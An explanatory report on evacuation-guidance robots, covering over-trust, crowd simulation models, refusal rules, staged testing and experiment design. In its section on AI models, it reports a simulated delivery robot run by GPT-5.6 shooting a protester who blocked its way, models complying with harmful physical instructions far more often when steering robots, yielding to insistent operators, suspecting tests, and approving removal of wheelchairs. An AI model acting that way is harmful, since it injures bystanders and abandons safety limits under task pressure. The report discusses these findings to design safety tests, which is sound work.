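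The calculation treats the five people as independent. If a father shouts that the stairs are on fire and his three children repeat it, the robot has only one independent report. Several people could also agree to lie, so the robot should treat objections as a reason to check its sensors or call the control room.

The robot should try to find out what people know before it gives its own assessment. In the drone experiment, people's answers were more accurate before the robot gave its opinion than afterwards. At a quiet junction, the robot could ask the first person to arrive, "Is that way clear?" before giving directions. It should also keep a record of an objection even if the person gives in. If a man says there is smoke on the stairs and then follows the robot towards them, the robot should not treat his report as withdrawn.

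### Asking a person to confirm

Staff can catch mistakes that the robot can't, such as a route blocked by a fence that went up last week. But staff can over-trust the robot too. The drone operators had the final decision, just as a control room would, and they still deferred to random advice. Before recommending a route, the robot should therefore send the control room its camera picture and the objections it has heard. Staff there should decide which way looks safe and record that decision before seeing the robot's choice. This may not be enough, since the drone operators also answered first and then changed their minds.

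Confirmation takes time as well. If 2.6 people arrive every second, as on the staircase in the earlier example, a 30-second wait affects 78 people. The robot can avoid most of this delay by keeping to the evacuation plan's default route while it waits, as it would if it lost radio contact. It then needs confirmation mainly for changes to the plan, which are also most likely to surprise people.

Future robots may be able to detect over-trust in individual people. Penn State's *CAREER* describes a US government-funded project, due to run until May 2027, that aims to develop robots that can detect over-trust and correct it with commands and explanations. It also aims to enable robots to assert their authority, which could make over-trust worse if a robot does it at the wrong moment.

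### What caution costs when the robot is right

A remedy that makes people doubt a faulty robot may also make them doubt a working one. If *w* is the chance that the robot is wrong in a particular fire, the expected number of extra deaths is

(1 − w) × people who ignore a correct robot × added risk of ignoring it + w × people who follow a wrong robot × added risk of following it

Suppose 1,000 people pass the robot, and that ignoring it when it is right raises a person's risk of death by 2 percentage points, while following it when it is wrong raises the risk by 20. Suppose also that the Merced figures apply whether the robot is right or wrong, so 69 per cent of people follow a humanlike robot and 49 per cent follow a plainer one. The study did not test how many people follow a robot that is right.

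The last column of the table shows the humanlike robot with a safeguard that makes it withdraw in 80 per cent of the fires where it is wrong and 5 per cent of those where it is right. When it withdraws, nobody gets guidance, and the people it would have misled find a safe way out by themselves.

| How often the robot is wrong | Humanlike robot | Plain robot | Humanlike robot that withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
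| 1 fire in 100 | 7.5 deaths | 11.1 deaths | 7.1 deaths |
| 5 fires in 100 | 12.8 | 14.6 | 7.9 |
| 10 fires in 100 | 19.4 | 19.0 | 9.0 |

On these assumptions, the plain robot is safer only if the robot is wrong in more than one fire in 11, and a robot that unreliable shouldn't guide anyone. This threshold depends heavily on how many people ignore the plain robot when it is right. If it loses 5 percentage points of its followers in those cases instead of 20, it becomes safer once the robot is wrong in more than about one fire in 41.

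Withdrawing does better because it mostly affects the fires in which the robot is wrong. But the 80 per cent detection rate is a guess. If the robot detected only 20 per cent of its mistakes, withdrawing would cause more deaths than it prevented at an error rate of one fire in 100, and would help only slightly at five in 100.

The averages also don't show how much the death toll depends on whether the robot is right. Without the safeguard, about six people die from ignoring the humanlike robot when it is right, and 138 die from following it when it is wrong. An operator may reasonably accept a slightly worse average to make a disaster on that scale less likely.

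An operator can start replacing these guesses with measurements before there is a fire. The robot can run the same checks on its daily rounds and record how often its sensors disagree about corridors that staff know are clear, which gives a rough false alarm rate. To find out how many real mistakes the robot detects, staff can close a door or give it an old map during a drill and see whether it withdraws.

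## Simulating the crowd, the robots and the refusals

Operators can use drills to measure how often a robot detects its own mistakes, but they cannot test a refusal rule on 300 people in a real fire. They can instead simulate the same fire thousands of times, changing the rule each time. The results depend on how the simulated people move and, even more, on how they react to the robot.

### How simulated people move

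One of the most widely used models, the *social force model*, treats each person as a disc that forces push around. Helbing, Farkas and Vicsek, in *Simulating Dynamical Features of Escape Panic*, give this version:

mass × acceleration = drive + forces from other people + forces from walls

The *drive* pushes a person towards the velocity they want. It equals mass × (desired velocity − actual velocity) ÷ τ, where τ is the time a person takes to adjust, about half a second. Other people exert three forces:

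- *Distance-keeping* pushes people apart before they touch. It equals A × exp(−gap ÷ B), where A is 2,000 newtons and B is 8 centimetres.
- A *body force* resists squeezing once they touch, with 1,200 newtons for each centimetre of overlap.
- *Sliding friction* slows people who rub past each other. It grows with the overlap and with the difference in their speeds.

Walls exert the same three forces. Suppose a man of 80 kilograms wants to walk at 1.5 metres per second but is stuck behind someone standing still. His driving force is 80 × 1.5 ÷ 0.5 = 240 newtons, and the distance-keeping force balances it at a gap of 17 centimetres. If he wanted to walk at only 1 metre per second, he would stop 20 centimetres away. In the model, impatient people therefore pack together more tightly, until they touch and friction slows them.

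The direction each person wants to take can depend on the people nearby:

direction = (1 − p) × own choice + p × average direction of neighbours

In a simulated smoky room with 90 people and two hidden exits, Helbing and colleagues found that more people escaped when p, the tendency to follow others, was intermediate. When p was high, the crowd jammed at one exit. *Pedestrian, Crowd, and Evacuation Dynamics* (2013) also describes how imitation leads people to overcrowd some exits and overlook others. But Haghani and Ronchi (2023), in *Revisiting the paper "Simulating dynamical features of escape panic"*, find that later experiments do not support such blind herding. People influence each other but also consider other things, and how much they imitate depends on the crowd's size, how urgent the situation seems and how well they know the building.

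Helbing and colleagues could not find data from real escapes to test the model. They chose A and B partly so that people who want to walk at a calm 0.8 metres per second would pass through a door with one metre of usable width at a rate of 0.73 per second. That is little more than half the handbook's maximum of 1.3. In the same model, 200 people in a hurry get out in about 120 seconds, or 1.7 per second. So the result depends heavily on desired speed, which Haghani and Ronchi point out has no clear physical meaning in a queue. They also note that the forces are very hard to measure. An operator should therefore adjust the model until it reproduces the flow through the building's own doors.

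Simulators still use the original values. *An evacuation simulator for pedestrian dynamics based on the Social Force Model* (López, Mazzone and colleagues, 2025) presents a free program whose menus let people without programming skills set up a corridor, its rooms and the people in them. Everyone leaves by an exit at one end of the corridor, so the program would need a choice of exits before it could test a guidance robot. It also records positions only every ten seconds, so it can miss a brief peak in density.

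A *grid model* is simpler and divides the floor into squares, typically about 40 centimetres wide. Each person can step into a free square next to them. This simplicity makes the model fast enough for large buildings. It can simulate queues but not crushes, because people can't push each other and each square holds only one person, which limits density to 6.25 people per square metre.

A *flow model* treats the crowd as a fluid and tracks the density and average velocity on each patch of floor. Density changes only when people walk in or out:

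change in number of people = people entering − people leaving

Such a model suits very large crowds, because adding people does not make it slower to run. But it contains no individuals who could ask a robot for anything. *Multi-Robot-Guided Crowd Evacuation* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) links the two levels by deriving equations for density from the forces on individuals, assuming that people at the same spot move at the same velocity. That assumption fails when a man turns back while the woman beside him follows the robot. Testing refusals therefore requires a model of individuals, plus separate rules for what each of them decides.

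### Early simulations with robots

In *Incorporating a Model of Human Panic Behavior for Robotic-Based Emergency Evacuation*, Robinette and Howard simulated robots as leaders. The simulation had about 100 people, in 20 groups, in a square space with an exit at each corner. Four robots gathered the people they could find, led them to the nearest exit and went back for stragglers. Many more people got out with the robots than without them. But the comparison favoured the robots, because people who could see no exit, robot or other person wandered at random, and people followed a robot almost as soon as they saw one.

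A later simulation treated robots as sources of information. Robinette, Vela and Howard, in *Information Propagation Applied to Robot-Assisted Evacuation*, modelled the 2003 fire at the Station nightclub in Rhode Island, which killed 100 people. They put 440 people in a simplified copy of the club and counted how many got out through the doors within a minute. Everyone first headed roughly for the main entrance. Some were "true believers", who kept to their choice whatever others did. The rest adopted the exit of the most confident person they could see, and became a little less confident than that person.

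About 220 people escaped through the doors in the real fire. The researchers concluded that 30 to 70 per cent of the crowd had probably been true believers, because the simulation gave similar numbers of survivors in that range. Even within this wide range, the simulated total at 40 per cent differed from the real one by more than chance would easily explain.

Robinette and colleagues then added four robots that moved around on timers and gave directions. Anyone who believed a robot became fully convinced of its route. When everyone believed the robots, over 100 more people got out within the minute. When nobody did, the robots made no clear difference, so they did not seriously obstruct the crowd. The researchers concluded that at least 30 per cent of people had to believe the robots for survival to improve significantly.

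Thirty per cent is the share at which 30 runs were enough to detect an improvement at every level of true believers tested, so designers shouldn't treat it as a target. Twenty per cent was enough at all levels but one, and an even smaller share might have been enough with more runs. The model also assumes that believers win others over. In the virtual office experiment described earlier, the crowd instead cut the share of people who followed pointing robots from 27 to 2 per cent.

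The robots sometimes sent people to a holding area inside the club to keep the exits from clogging, and everyone who believed them went. Real people would probably object to waiting in a burning nightclub, but the simulation didn't allow anyone to object.

### Newer ways to add robots

Recent simulations often train the leader instead of giving it fixed rules. *An effective control of large systems of active particles* (2025) has a robot learn how to lead a simulated crowd out. In *Coordinated Autonomous Drones for Human-Centered Fire Evacuation in Partially Observable Urban Environments*, Mendoza, Kalanther and colleagues (2025) trained two drones on a grid with a spreading fire. One searched from above while the other flew lower to reach the evacuee, who got to safety much sooner with their help. With only one evacuee, the simulation used random numbers for the influence of neighbours on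 that person's panic. The drones earned their largest reward for reaching the evacuee, so they had little incentive to learn what to do if the person then refused to come.

Chen, Meghjani and Prasetyo (2024), in *Robot Guided Evacuation with Viewpoint Constraints*, plan a drone's path so that the person behind it can keep it in sight. They tested this in simulation and with a real drone, but again with someone willing to follow.

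A simulated robot also has to take up space. *On the Benefits of Robot Platooning for Navigating Crowded Environments* (2024) uses a social force model in which people avoid robots no more strongly than they avoid each other. As a result, their personal space often overlaps the robot's body, even when the robot is still. Dense crowds in the model could also start moving backwards before any robots were added. An operator who sees a crowd do this in a simulated evacuation should suspect the model before blaming the refusal rule.

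Agrawal, Dengler and Bennewitz (2024), in *Evaluating Robot Influence on Pedestrian Behavior Models for Crowd Simulation and Benchmarking*, model a robot's effect on pedestrians as a separate force, estimated from recordings of real pedestrians. They run each scene with and without that force to measure how far the robot makes people change course. The same method could show how much a robot obstructs a doorway while it argues with someone.

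Robots can also steer the density of a whole crowd. In the model by Zheng and colleagues, each robot carries an arrow that pulls people in its direction, more weakly the farther away they are. The robots spread out to cover as much of the building as possible, then turn their arrows in response to the measured density until the crowd has gathered in the safe places. *Multi-Robot-Assisted Human Crowd Evacuation using Navigation Velocity Fields* (2022) takes a similar approach but has the robots change position. Both papers prove mathematically that the method steers the simulated crowd as intended.

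Those proofs assume that everybody within range feels the pull, so they don't cover people who ignore the arrows. If only 27 per cent of people follow a robot, the simulation should remove the pull for the other 73 per cent, not weaken it for everyone. A weaker pull would make the whole crowd drift slightly towards the robot's exit, whereas each real person chooses one exit or the other.

Wagner, Zhu and Lin note in *Interactive and collaborative robot-assisted emergency evacuations* that the computation needed to plan the robots' own movements can grow exponentially with the number of robots. They therefore plan each robot's route separately in advance. If two robots get in each other's way, the lower-ranked one treats the other as a moving obstacle.

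### Finding a route through a growing fire

Many of these simulations give the robot a safe destination from the start. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has developed a program called Safe Step that looks for a safe route while the fire spreads. It is meant for electronic exit signs, but a robot could use it too.

*Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations* (Fang, Tam and colleagues, 2025) describes a route-planning program trained by trial and error, using a building's layout and the output of a NIST fire simulator. The program scored better when a route had a lower *fractional effective dose*, which is the amount of toxic gas a person has taken in as a fraction of the dose expected to incapacitate them. The dose adds up along the route, so a short walk through thick smoke can be worse than a long one through clear air.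 According to NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires One Safe Step*, the program would use the building's sensors to update its advice during a real emergency, so it wouldn't have to simulate the fire.

The team compared Safe Step with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path. In one test case, Safe Step's route cut the dose by about 62 per cent. In the other, it found a usable route where Dijkstra's algorithm failed. On a more complicated floor, it consistently found routes with lower doses from different starting points. Dijkstra's algorithm used only current conditions, so these results mainly show the value of predicting the fire, not that Safe Step would beat a conventional algorithm given the same prediction.

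Safe Step currently handles a single storey and doesn't account for queues, so it could send everyone to the same exit. NIST plans a version with many evacuees who affect each other, and researchers estimate that such technology could start to appear in five to ten years. For now, a program like this could help a robot warn someone truthfully that the exit they want is more dangerous for them, but it could not estimate how much their choice would endanger others.

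### Learning from real evacuees

Researchers can also base simulated people on recordings of real ones. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, recorded 14 people, one at a time, in a surprise smoke-alarm test like the one described earlier, with a remote-controlled robot. They used the video to train a model that predicts a person's position a quarter of a second ahead from the earlier positions of the person and the robot.

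In the same building, the predictions were wrong by an average of 9.9 centimetres, about a third of the distance someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers in the quarter of a second being predicted. The paper doesn't compare the model with the simple guess that people keep walking as they were. When the researchers tried the model on people in a virtual building, the average error rose to 6.7 metres, enough to put someone in the wrong corridor.

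Two of the 14 people did not follow the robot, and the researchers left them out, so the model can simulate only people who follow. It may help a robot judge how fast to lead, but data from those two people would have been the most useful for simulating refusals.

In *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar and Wagner (2023) hope to build a catalogue of such models, so that a simulated person could behave like a typical participant, a particular one or a random variation. They planned to record people whose robot changed direction midway, led them through a closed door or told them to shelter, and people who saw others ignore the robot. Recording people whose request the robot turns down would also be useful. Nayyar and Wagner warn that researchers would have to recheck the models in person from time to time, because a different robot or building could change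 how people behave.

A simulation also needs to model groups. In *Investigating exit choices in fire evacuation using multi-user virtual reality experiments*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 127 people through virtual fires, alone or in groups of up to four. Groups tended to split up, especially the larger ones, and pairs were the most common result. When choosing an exit, people considered smoke, distance and whether they knew the exit, as well as what the rest of their group chose.

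Family ties may be stronger. Robinette and Howard cite interviews with 128 survivors of a 1973 fire at the Summerland leisure centre, which found that families were much more likely than friends to stay together, and that casual acquaintances rarely did. A simulator should therefore give each group its own chance of splitting, close to zero for a parent with a small child and higher for four colleagues. *A Social Force Model for Companion Groups Considering Relative-Weight Attraction* (2025) includes groups that follow a leader. In such a model, a mother who turns back can take her family with her, so one request can affect how four people move.

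### A plan for testing a refusal rule

1. Write down the decision and the pass mark before running anything. The decision might be whether a robot may leave its junction to escort someone, and the pass mark that no rule leaves more people inside than an ordinary exit sign would.
2. Draw the building with its furniture and real door widths. The Station model had no furniture, and it put the corridor where many people died outside the building.
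3. Choose a dozen or more fires in different places, and at least one dangerous crowd without a fire.
4. Create people with different walking speeds, delays before leaving, companions and knowledge of the exits.
5. Add the robots, then have people make requests at random times. Decide what happens after a refusal, such as whether the person follows, argues or walks off.
6. Run every rule on the same people and the same fires. Robinette and colleagues reused their random numbers in this way, which keeps luck from favouring one rule.
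7. Change the settings in the table below and repeat.

| Setting | Values to try | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | 2, 27, 75 and 95 per cent | These cover the range in experiments with people |
| Share of people making a request | 0, 1, 5 and 10 per cent | Guesses, until drills supply a count |
| How often the robot is wrong about a route | 0, 5 and 20 per cent | A perfect robot, a good one and a poor one |
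| Refusal rule | Grant everything; refuse everything; refuse if the robot estimates that someone would be left inside; ask the control room and wait 30 seconds | The first two show whether the others are worth having |

This makes 192 combinations. With 100 runs of each, at a minute per run, the whole set takes 320 hours on one processor or ten hours on 32. But 100 runs can miss a rare disaster. If a rule leaves people inside in one fire out of 100, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the runs will show it. With 300 runs, the chance falls to 5 per cent, so the operator should run the most promising rules at least 300 times each.

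For each run, the operator should record the time at which 95 per cent of people are out. This is steadier than the time of the last person, who may be stuck behind a simulated table. The operator should also record how many people are still inside after the safe time, so that the results include the other 5 per cent. The operator should measure peak density over small patches of floor, because an average over the whole room can hide a crush at the door. Finally, the operator should record results separately for the slowest tenth, chosen by walking speed before the run starts.

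The fifth measure is the number of wrong refusals. The operator can check each refusal by simulating the same fire again with that one request granted. The refusal was wrong if granting the request would have helped the person without leaving anyone else inside or making the crowd dangerously dense. The operator should count wrongly granted requests in the same way, because otherwise a robot that never refuses would get a perfect score on this measure.

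The next table applies these measures to the two-exit hall, where 40 people switch to exit A if the robot leaves its junction at a visitor's request. It adds two assumptions. Thirty of the 300 people walk at only 0.5 metres per second, so the plan sends them all to A, the nearer exit. People waiting at A spread out over 50 square metres.

| Rule (illustrative, calculated by hand) | 95% out | Peak density at A, per square metre | Inside after 150 s | Slowest tenth inside after 150 s | Wrong refusals |
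|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant the escort | 146 s | 3.1 | 10 | 10 of 30 | None made |
| Refuse the escort | 123 s | 2.3 | 0 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 1 |

All ten people left inside are slow walkers. They reach exit A about 23 seconds after everyone else and join the back of the queue, behind the 40 who switched. Granting one visitor's request therefore puts only the slowest people in danger, which the total alone would not have shown. The refusal is right at a flow of 1.3 people per second for each metre of door, but it would count as wrong at 1.5, because everyone would have got out even if the request were granted.

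The operator should report how much the results vary as well as the average. *A Social Force Model for Companion Groups* does this for the time at which 90 per cent of people are out, giving the minimum, the maximum, the standard deviation and the number of valid runs.

### Checking the simulator

The international standard ISO 20414, published in 2020, sets out how to check models of building evacuations. *Verification* means checking that the software does what its makers intended. For example, a simulated person who walks at 1 metre per second should take 40 seconds to cover 40 metres. *Validation* means checking that the results match what real people do.

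A simulation of refusals needs extra verification tests. If nobody makes a request, all four refusal rules must give identical results. If nobody follows the robots, the robots should affect the results only by taking up space. If everyone follows them, everyone should end up on the route the robots indicate.

To validate the simulation, the operator should compare it with data that wasn't used to set it up. The Station model produces about 220 survivors, but this doesn't validate it, because the researchers chose the share of true believers to match that number. A better test would be whether the same share predicts how many people used each door, or what happened in a different fire. For a guidance robot, the operator could set the model up with data from one drill and see whether it predicts the next.

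Checking cannot make up for missing data on how a crowd reacts when a robot refuses someone in it. In the simulations by Robinette, Zheng, Mendoza and their colleagues, people may follow a robot or fail to, but they never ask it for anything. In *Beyond Collision Avoidance*, people met the robots one at a time, and the paper leaves crowds to future work. In the firefighting game described earlier, each player dealt with the robot's refusal alone.

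A simulation needs to model how many people nearby notice a refusal, how many of them stop to watch or go with the person who was refused, how long the argument blocks the way, and whether the people who saw it still follow the robot afterwards. Each of these could change which rule works best. For example, a refusal that keeps the robot at its junction does little good if the people around it then stop following its directions.

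Until someone measures these reactions, the operator can work out how bad they would have to be to change the decision. In the two-exit hall, up to 30 people can switch to exit A without anyone being left inside. If only 20 people can see or hear the refusal, refusing is still the better choice even if all of them go to A. If 100 people can and 40 of them go to A, refusing leaves as many people inside as granting the escort would have.

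## Testing with people before the robot is used

Measuring how a crowd reacts to a refusal requires a test in which a robot refuses one person in a group. The operator should begin with tests in which nobody can get hurt, and move on only when the robot has passed. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner similarly recommends that researchers run large virtual experiments first and then a few realistic ones to check the most promising results.

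| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted scenarios | Testers make prepared requests, in simulation and then in an empty building | Whether the robot follows its rule | How people react |
| Virtual reality | Volunteers meet the robot through a headset, alone and in groups | Which answer or route people accept more readily | How many would accept it in the real building |
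| Staged alarms | Volunteers meet the real robot and an alarm they didn't expect | People's first reactions when surprised | Crowding and severe fear |
| Full drills | Everyone leaves the building, with staff and robots in their usual roles | Whether queues, radios and helpers work together | Behaviour in real danger |
| Supervised use | A member of staff watches the robot at work and can stop it | Faults that take months to appear | Rare disasters |

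If the operator changes the refusal rule after a failed drill, the robot should repeat the scripted scenarios, because a change that corrects one response can make another wrong.

### Scripted scenarios and AI models

In a scripted scenario, a tester makes a request and compares the robot's answer with the one the operator wants. If the robot follows fixed rules, these tests mainly catch programming errors. A robot run by a general AI model needs many more scenarios, because nobody has written down how it will respond.

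In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), every language model walked a simulated humanoid to its goal in every navigation episode, but the best model succeeded in only 61 of 100 episodes across ten household and industrial tasks.

A model's behavior is harder to predict when something unexpected happens during a task. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026) gave five models control of a simulated robot whose only job was to deliver a package. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the warehouse entrance in 21 of 30 runs, then carried on with the delivery. In another scene, a man was beating a warehouse worker, and Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone.

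Shooting the attacker at least defended somebody, but the protester was only in the way. Many people will be in the way when a guidance robot needs to get past, and a heavy robot can hurt them without a gun. The operator should therefore remove any tool or movement the robot doesn't need. The results are also another reason to test each new version of a model. OpenAI makes both GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra, so an operator could not have predicted how either would behave from the manufacturer alone.

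Asking a model what it would do is a poor test of what it will do when it controls a robot. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, gave seven models harmful instructions, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner. The models refused 73 per cent of these requests in text, but only 19 per cent when they steered a simulated robot's grippers using camera images. On a real robot, six of the models refused in 18 per cent of 612 trials. The simulation was less accurate when models controlled the robot's joints directly, as they refused 31 per cent of requests in simulation and 41 per cent on the real robot.

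*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gave models innocent instructions in scenes that contained a hazard. Unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent of episodes in chat to 47 per cent when the models controlled a simulated arm. Three models with publicly available weights accounted for the increase, while the three closed models showed no measurable change. Sun and colleagues, however, found that every model refused less often once it controlled a robot. Both studies tested GPT-6 Astra, so the choice of tasks probably explains part of the disagreement. An operator therefore can't rely on a good score from somebody else's tasks and needs to test scenarios set in its own building.

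The two studies also suggest how to write them:

- Pair each dangerous request with a harmless one that sounds the same. The safest models in Alt's tests showed signs of being too cautious when there was no hazard.
- Have the tester insist. Alt's scripted operator pushed back up to three times, and models gave way about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat.
- Let some dangers appear after the robot has set off. Only 12 of the 214 safety refusals that Sun and colleagues examined came partway through a task.
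- Begin with ordinary requests. Alt added one or two harmless tasks at the start because models that met a hazard immediately often suspected a test.

Some scenarios should include mobility aids, because someone on a crowded landing may tell the robot to get a wheelchair out of the way. Lindahl (2025), in a news article from Carnegie Mellon University, reports that AI models overwhelmingly approved a command to take a wheelchair, crutch or cane away from its user. Newer models may do better, but the operator should check whether the robot's model does.

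Retesting each version need not take long. *Inspect Robots* (2026) describes a test program in which evaluating an additional model took three to eight hours once the equipment was in place.

### How many clean trials are enough

Call a refusal *dangerous* if it puts someone at risk without protecting anyone else. Suppose the robot makes no dangerous refusals in 300 independent trials. If its true rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

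(1 − p)³⁰⁰

As with the simulated fires, this probability is about 5 per cent when p is 1 per cent. The operator can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than about 1 per cent, but cannot say that it is zero.

| Independent trials, all clean | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1 per cent rate of dangerous mistakes may be too high. At that rate, a robot that receives 50 requests per evacuation will make at least one such mistake in about two evacuations out of five.

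The first row applies to the delivery robot. If the three models that never shot anyone also had 30 runs of each scene, any of them could still have a true shooting rate of up to 9.5 per cent in a given scene.

The calculation is also valid only if each trial provides new information. Running 30 scenarios ten times each gives 300 trials, but if the robot always answers a scenario the same way, the operator has tested only 30 cases. Alt accounts for this by using the task, rather than the single run, as the unit of analysis when comparing chat with robot control. An operator will usually learn more from 300 different scenarios than from repeating a few.

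### What virtual reality can replace

Software can run thousands of scripted scenarios, but finding out how people respond requires volunteers, and virtual reality is the safest way to start testing with them. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* describes the most direct check of whether virtual reality works for testing guidance robots. The researchers repeated an earlier physical experiment in a matching virtual building. They registered their plan beforehand, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later. In both buildings, people followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit instead of a nearer one they knew.

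Exit choice, evacuation time and trust in the robot were closely matched in the virtual and real buildings. This is good evidence for using virtual reality to compare robots or messages, but similar results don't rule out a sizeable difference. For example, if 45 of 50 people in each building follow the robot, the true rates could differ by nearly 12 percentage points.

The researchers also used movements from virtual reality to predict people's positions in the real building, with an average error of 0.42 centimetres. A person walking at 1.2 metres per second covers that distance in less than a hundredth of a second, so the predictions were almost certainly for only a fraction of a second ahead. This accuracy doesn't mean the model can predict which exit someone will choose.

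Earlier comparisons gave less consistent results. Kinateder and Warren (2016), in *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, set off a fire alarm while 150 people, one at a time, did a picture-matching task in a real laboratory or a virtual copy. Some were alone. Others had a companion, played by an actor or a virtual character, who either walked out or ignored the alarm. The paper's statistics imply these numbers:

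| Companion | Left the real room | Left the virtual room |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Walked out | 23 of 25 | 15 of 25 |
| Ignored the alarm | 3 of 25 | 6 of 25 |

People took the alarm less seriously in virtual reality, and a companion who stayed put influenced them much less. If a robot refuses someone's command and that person stops walking, a virtual experiment may therefore underestimate how many others stop too.

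Kinateder and Warren also describe an earlier hotel experiment by Kobes and colleagues, in which some of the real alarms went off while participants were asleep. Exit signs influenced people more in the real hotel, while smoke influenced them more in the on-screen version.

Virtual tests seem better suited to checking whether people understand a robot. In *Assessment of Robot to Human Instruction Conveyance Modalities*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard tested robots that signalled "go left", "go forward", "turn around" or "stay". Sixty-four people watched simulated robots, 64 watched videos of real ones and 48 saw a robot in person. The three groups understood the signals about equally well, except those from one robot that used arm gestures without a screen. But nobody had to act on the signals, and the paper cites other research in which people were less willing to follow a robot's odd requests,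 such as throwing textbooks away, when it was on video than when it was in the room.

An operator can therefore use virtual reality to choose between two refusal messages, but needs a staged alarm to estimate how many people in the building will accept the better one.

### The ethics of a false emergency

A staged alarm works only if people don't expect it, so researchers usually hide the purpose of the study. Kinateder and Warren told volunteers they were studying visual attention and head movements. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Wagner, Holbrook and colleagues, 2022) describes a virtual tour of university buildings in which people answer surveys about the rooms, partly so that they assume no emergency will happen.

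Participants in a fake emergency may get hurt if they panic, but they may not behave realistically if they realise it is fake. Wagner adds that news of a fake emergency spreads quickly around a university, and so recommends finishing the experiment within a few days and nights if possible.

The American Psychological Association's ethics code bars psychologists from deceiving people about research likely to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. If they use deception in other research, they must explain it as early as is feasible, preferably when the person finishes taking part, and let people withdraw their data. Researchers testing a guidance robot may be tempted to delay the explanation, but they can meet this requirement by explaining everything on the day and asking participants to keep it to themselves until the study ends.

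Participants should know beforehand that researchers are withholding some details and that the study may include alarms or stressful events. This warning makes the alarm a little less surprising, but lets people decline for good reasons. During the test, a researcher should be close enough to stop anyone who starts to run. Kinateder and Warren stopped participants as soon as they reached the exit door. If other people are in the building, they and the fire service need to know about the test, and staff need an agreed phrase that means a fire is real.

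A refusal can also cause distress. Participants who followed a faulty robot past a safe exit may feel foolish, and those who persuaded others to follow it may feel guilty. The debriefing should explain that the researchers arranged the mistake and that many people respond in the same way. A follow-up call a few days later would let participants mention bad dreams or worries. Researchers should also use the mildest emergency that lets them answer their question. An alarm and perhaps some virtual smoke are enough to test refusals without simulating a gunman.

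Researchers can reasonably exclude people with asthma from a test with artificial smoke, people with photosensitive epilepsy from one with flashing lights, and people with serious heart disease or past trauma from a surprise alarm. Excluding everyone who is old or disabled is much harder to justify. It spares them discomfort, but in a real fire they would then meet a robot that nobody has tested with people like them. They should have the same choice as others about taking part, with adjustments such as an announced alarm, no smoke or a helper beside them.

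### The missing experiment

Researchers could use shared virtual reality to test whether groups of four will keep following a robot that refuses one member for the sake of the others. They could recruit families and colleagues as well as strangers.

Four people meet in a virtual office with two exits. Exit A is near but narrow, and Exit B is farther away. Each person earns £10 for getting out within a time limit. One member, chosen at random, earns another £10 for leaving by A, and the others don't know this. If the whole group goes to A, the last two will probably miss the time limit.

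This member is out on an errand when the alarm sounds and comes back past the corridor to B. The robot then offers to lead everyone to B, but the member has a reason to ask for A.

| Arm | The robot's answer | Corridor to B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees, and leads everyone to A | Clear |
| 2 | "No. Follow me to Exit B." | Clear |
| 3 | "Exit A is too slow for all of us. Follow me to Exit B." | Clear |
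| 4 | The same as in arm 3 | Full of smoke, which only the asker has seen |

In the fourth arm, the robot is wrong. The other three participants in each group can't tell whether the asker wants the bonus or has seen something, and people in real crowds have a similar problem. Some askers will say nothing, so the researchers should run a small pilot and raise the bonus until most of them ask. The main analysis should include groups whose asker stayed silent, because dropping them would make the arms harder to compare.

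The main measure is the share of the other three who follow the robot. A good message makes many people follow in arm 3 and few in arm 4. If it raises both shares equally, it has only made people more obedient, and the over-trust experiments suggest that could be deadly.

The researchers should also record what the asker does, how long the group stands still, whether anybody passes on the warning about smoke, and how fair each person thought the robot was. They should track movements as well as use questionnaires, because Wagner has found that people's accounts of their actions often conflict with the recordings. A later experiment could replace the robot with a human steward in arms 3 and 4 to test whether people defer even more to a person.

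Some groups should include an older person, a wheelchair user or somebody with poor sight or hearing, and these people should be the asker as often as anyone else. They should also help to plan the experiment. The equipment can exclude people by accident. In the system that Wagner and colleagues describe, for example, participants sit in a swivelling chair and walk through the virtual building with special shoes, so somebody who can't move their legs would need a hand control. The researchers should report the results for older and disabled participants separately, even if there are too few of these participants for a firm conclusion.

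### Why four people are not four cases

Suppose the researchers want to detect a fall in following from 80 to 60 per cent between two arms. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, with a 5 per cent risk of a false positive, the usual formula is

people per arm = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.8 − 0.6)²

which gives about 79. But this assumes that each person decides independently, and people in a group watch each other. If one colleague follows the robot, the other two are likely to follow as well. To correct for this, researchers multiply the number of people by the *design effect*:

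1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of people measured in each group, which is three, not counting the asker. The correlation ρ is 0 if these people decide independently and 1 if they always do the same thing.

| Correlation within groups | Groups needed per arm | Participants in all four arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 432 |
| 0.2 | 37 | 592 |
| 0.5 | 53 | 848 |
| 1 | 79 | 1,264 |

Nobody knows the correlation for refusals, so the pilot should also estimate it. It could be high, judging by how strongly a single companion influenced people in the real laboratory. A team that can't recruit 848 people could start with arms 3 and 4, which would require half as many.

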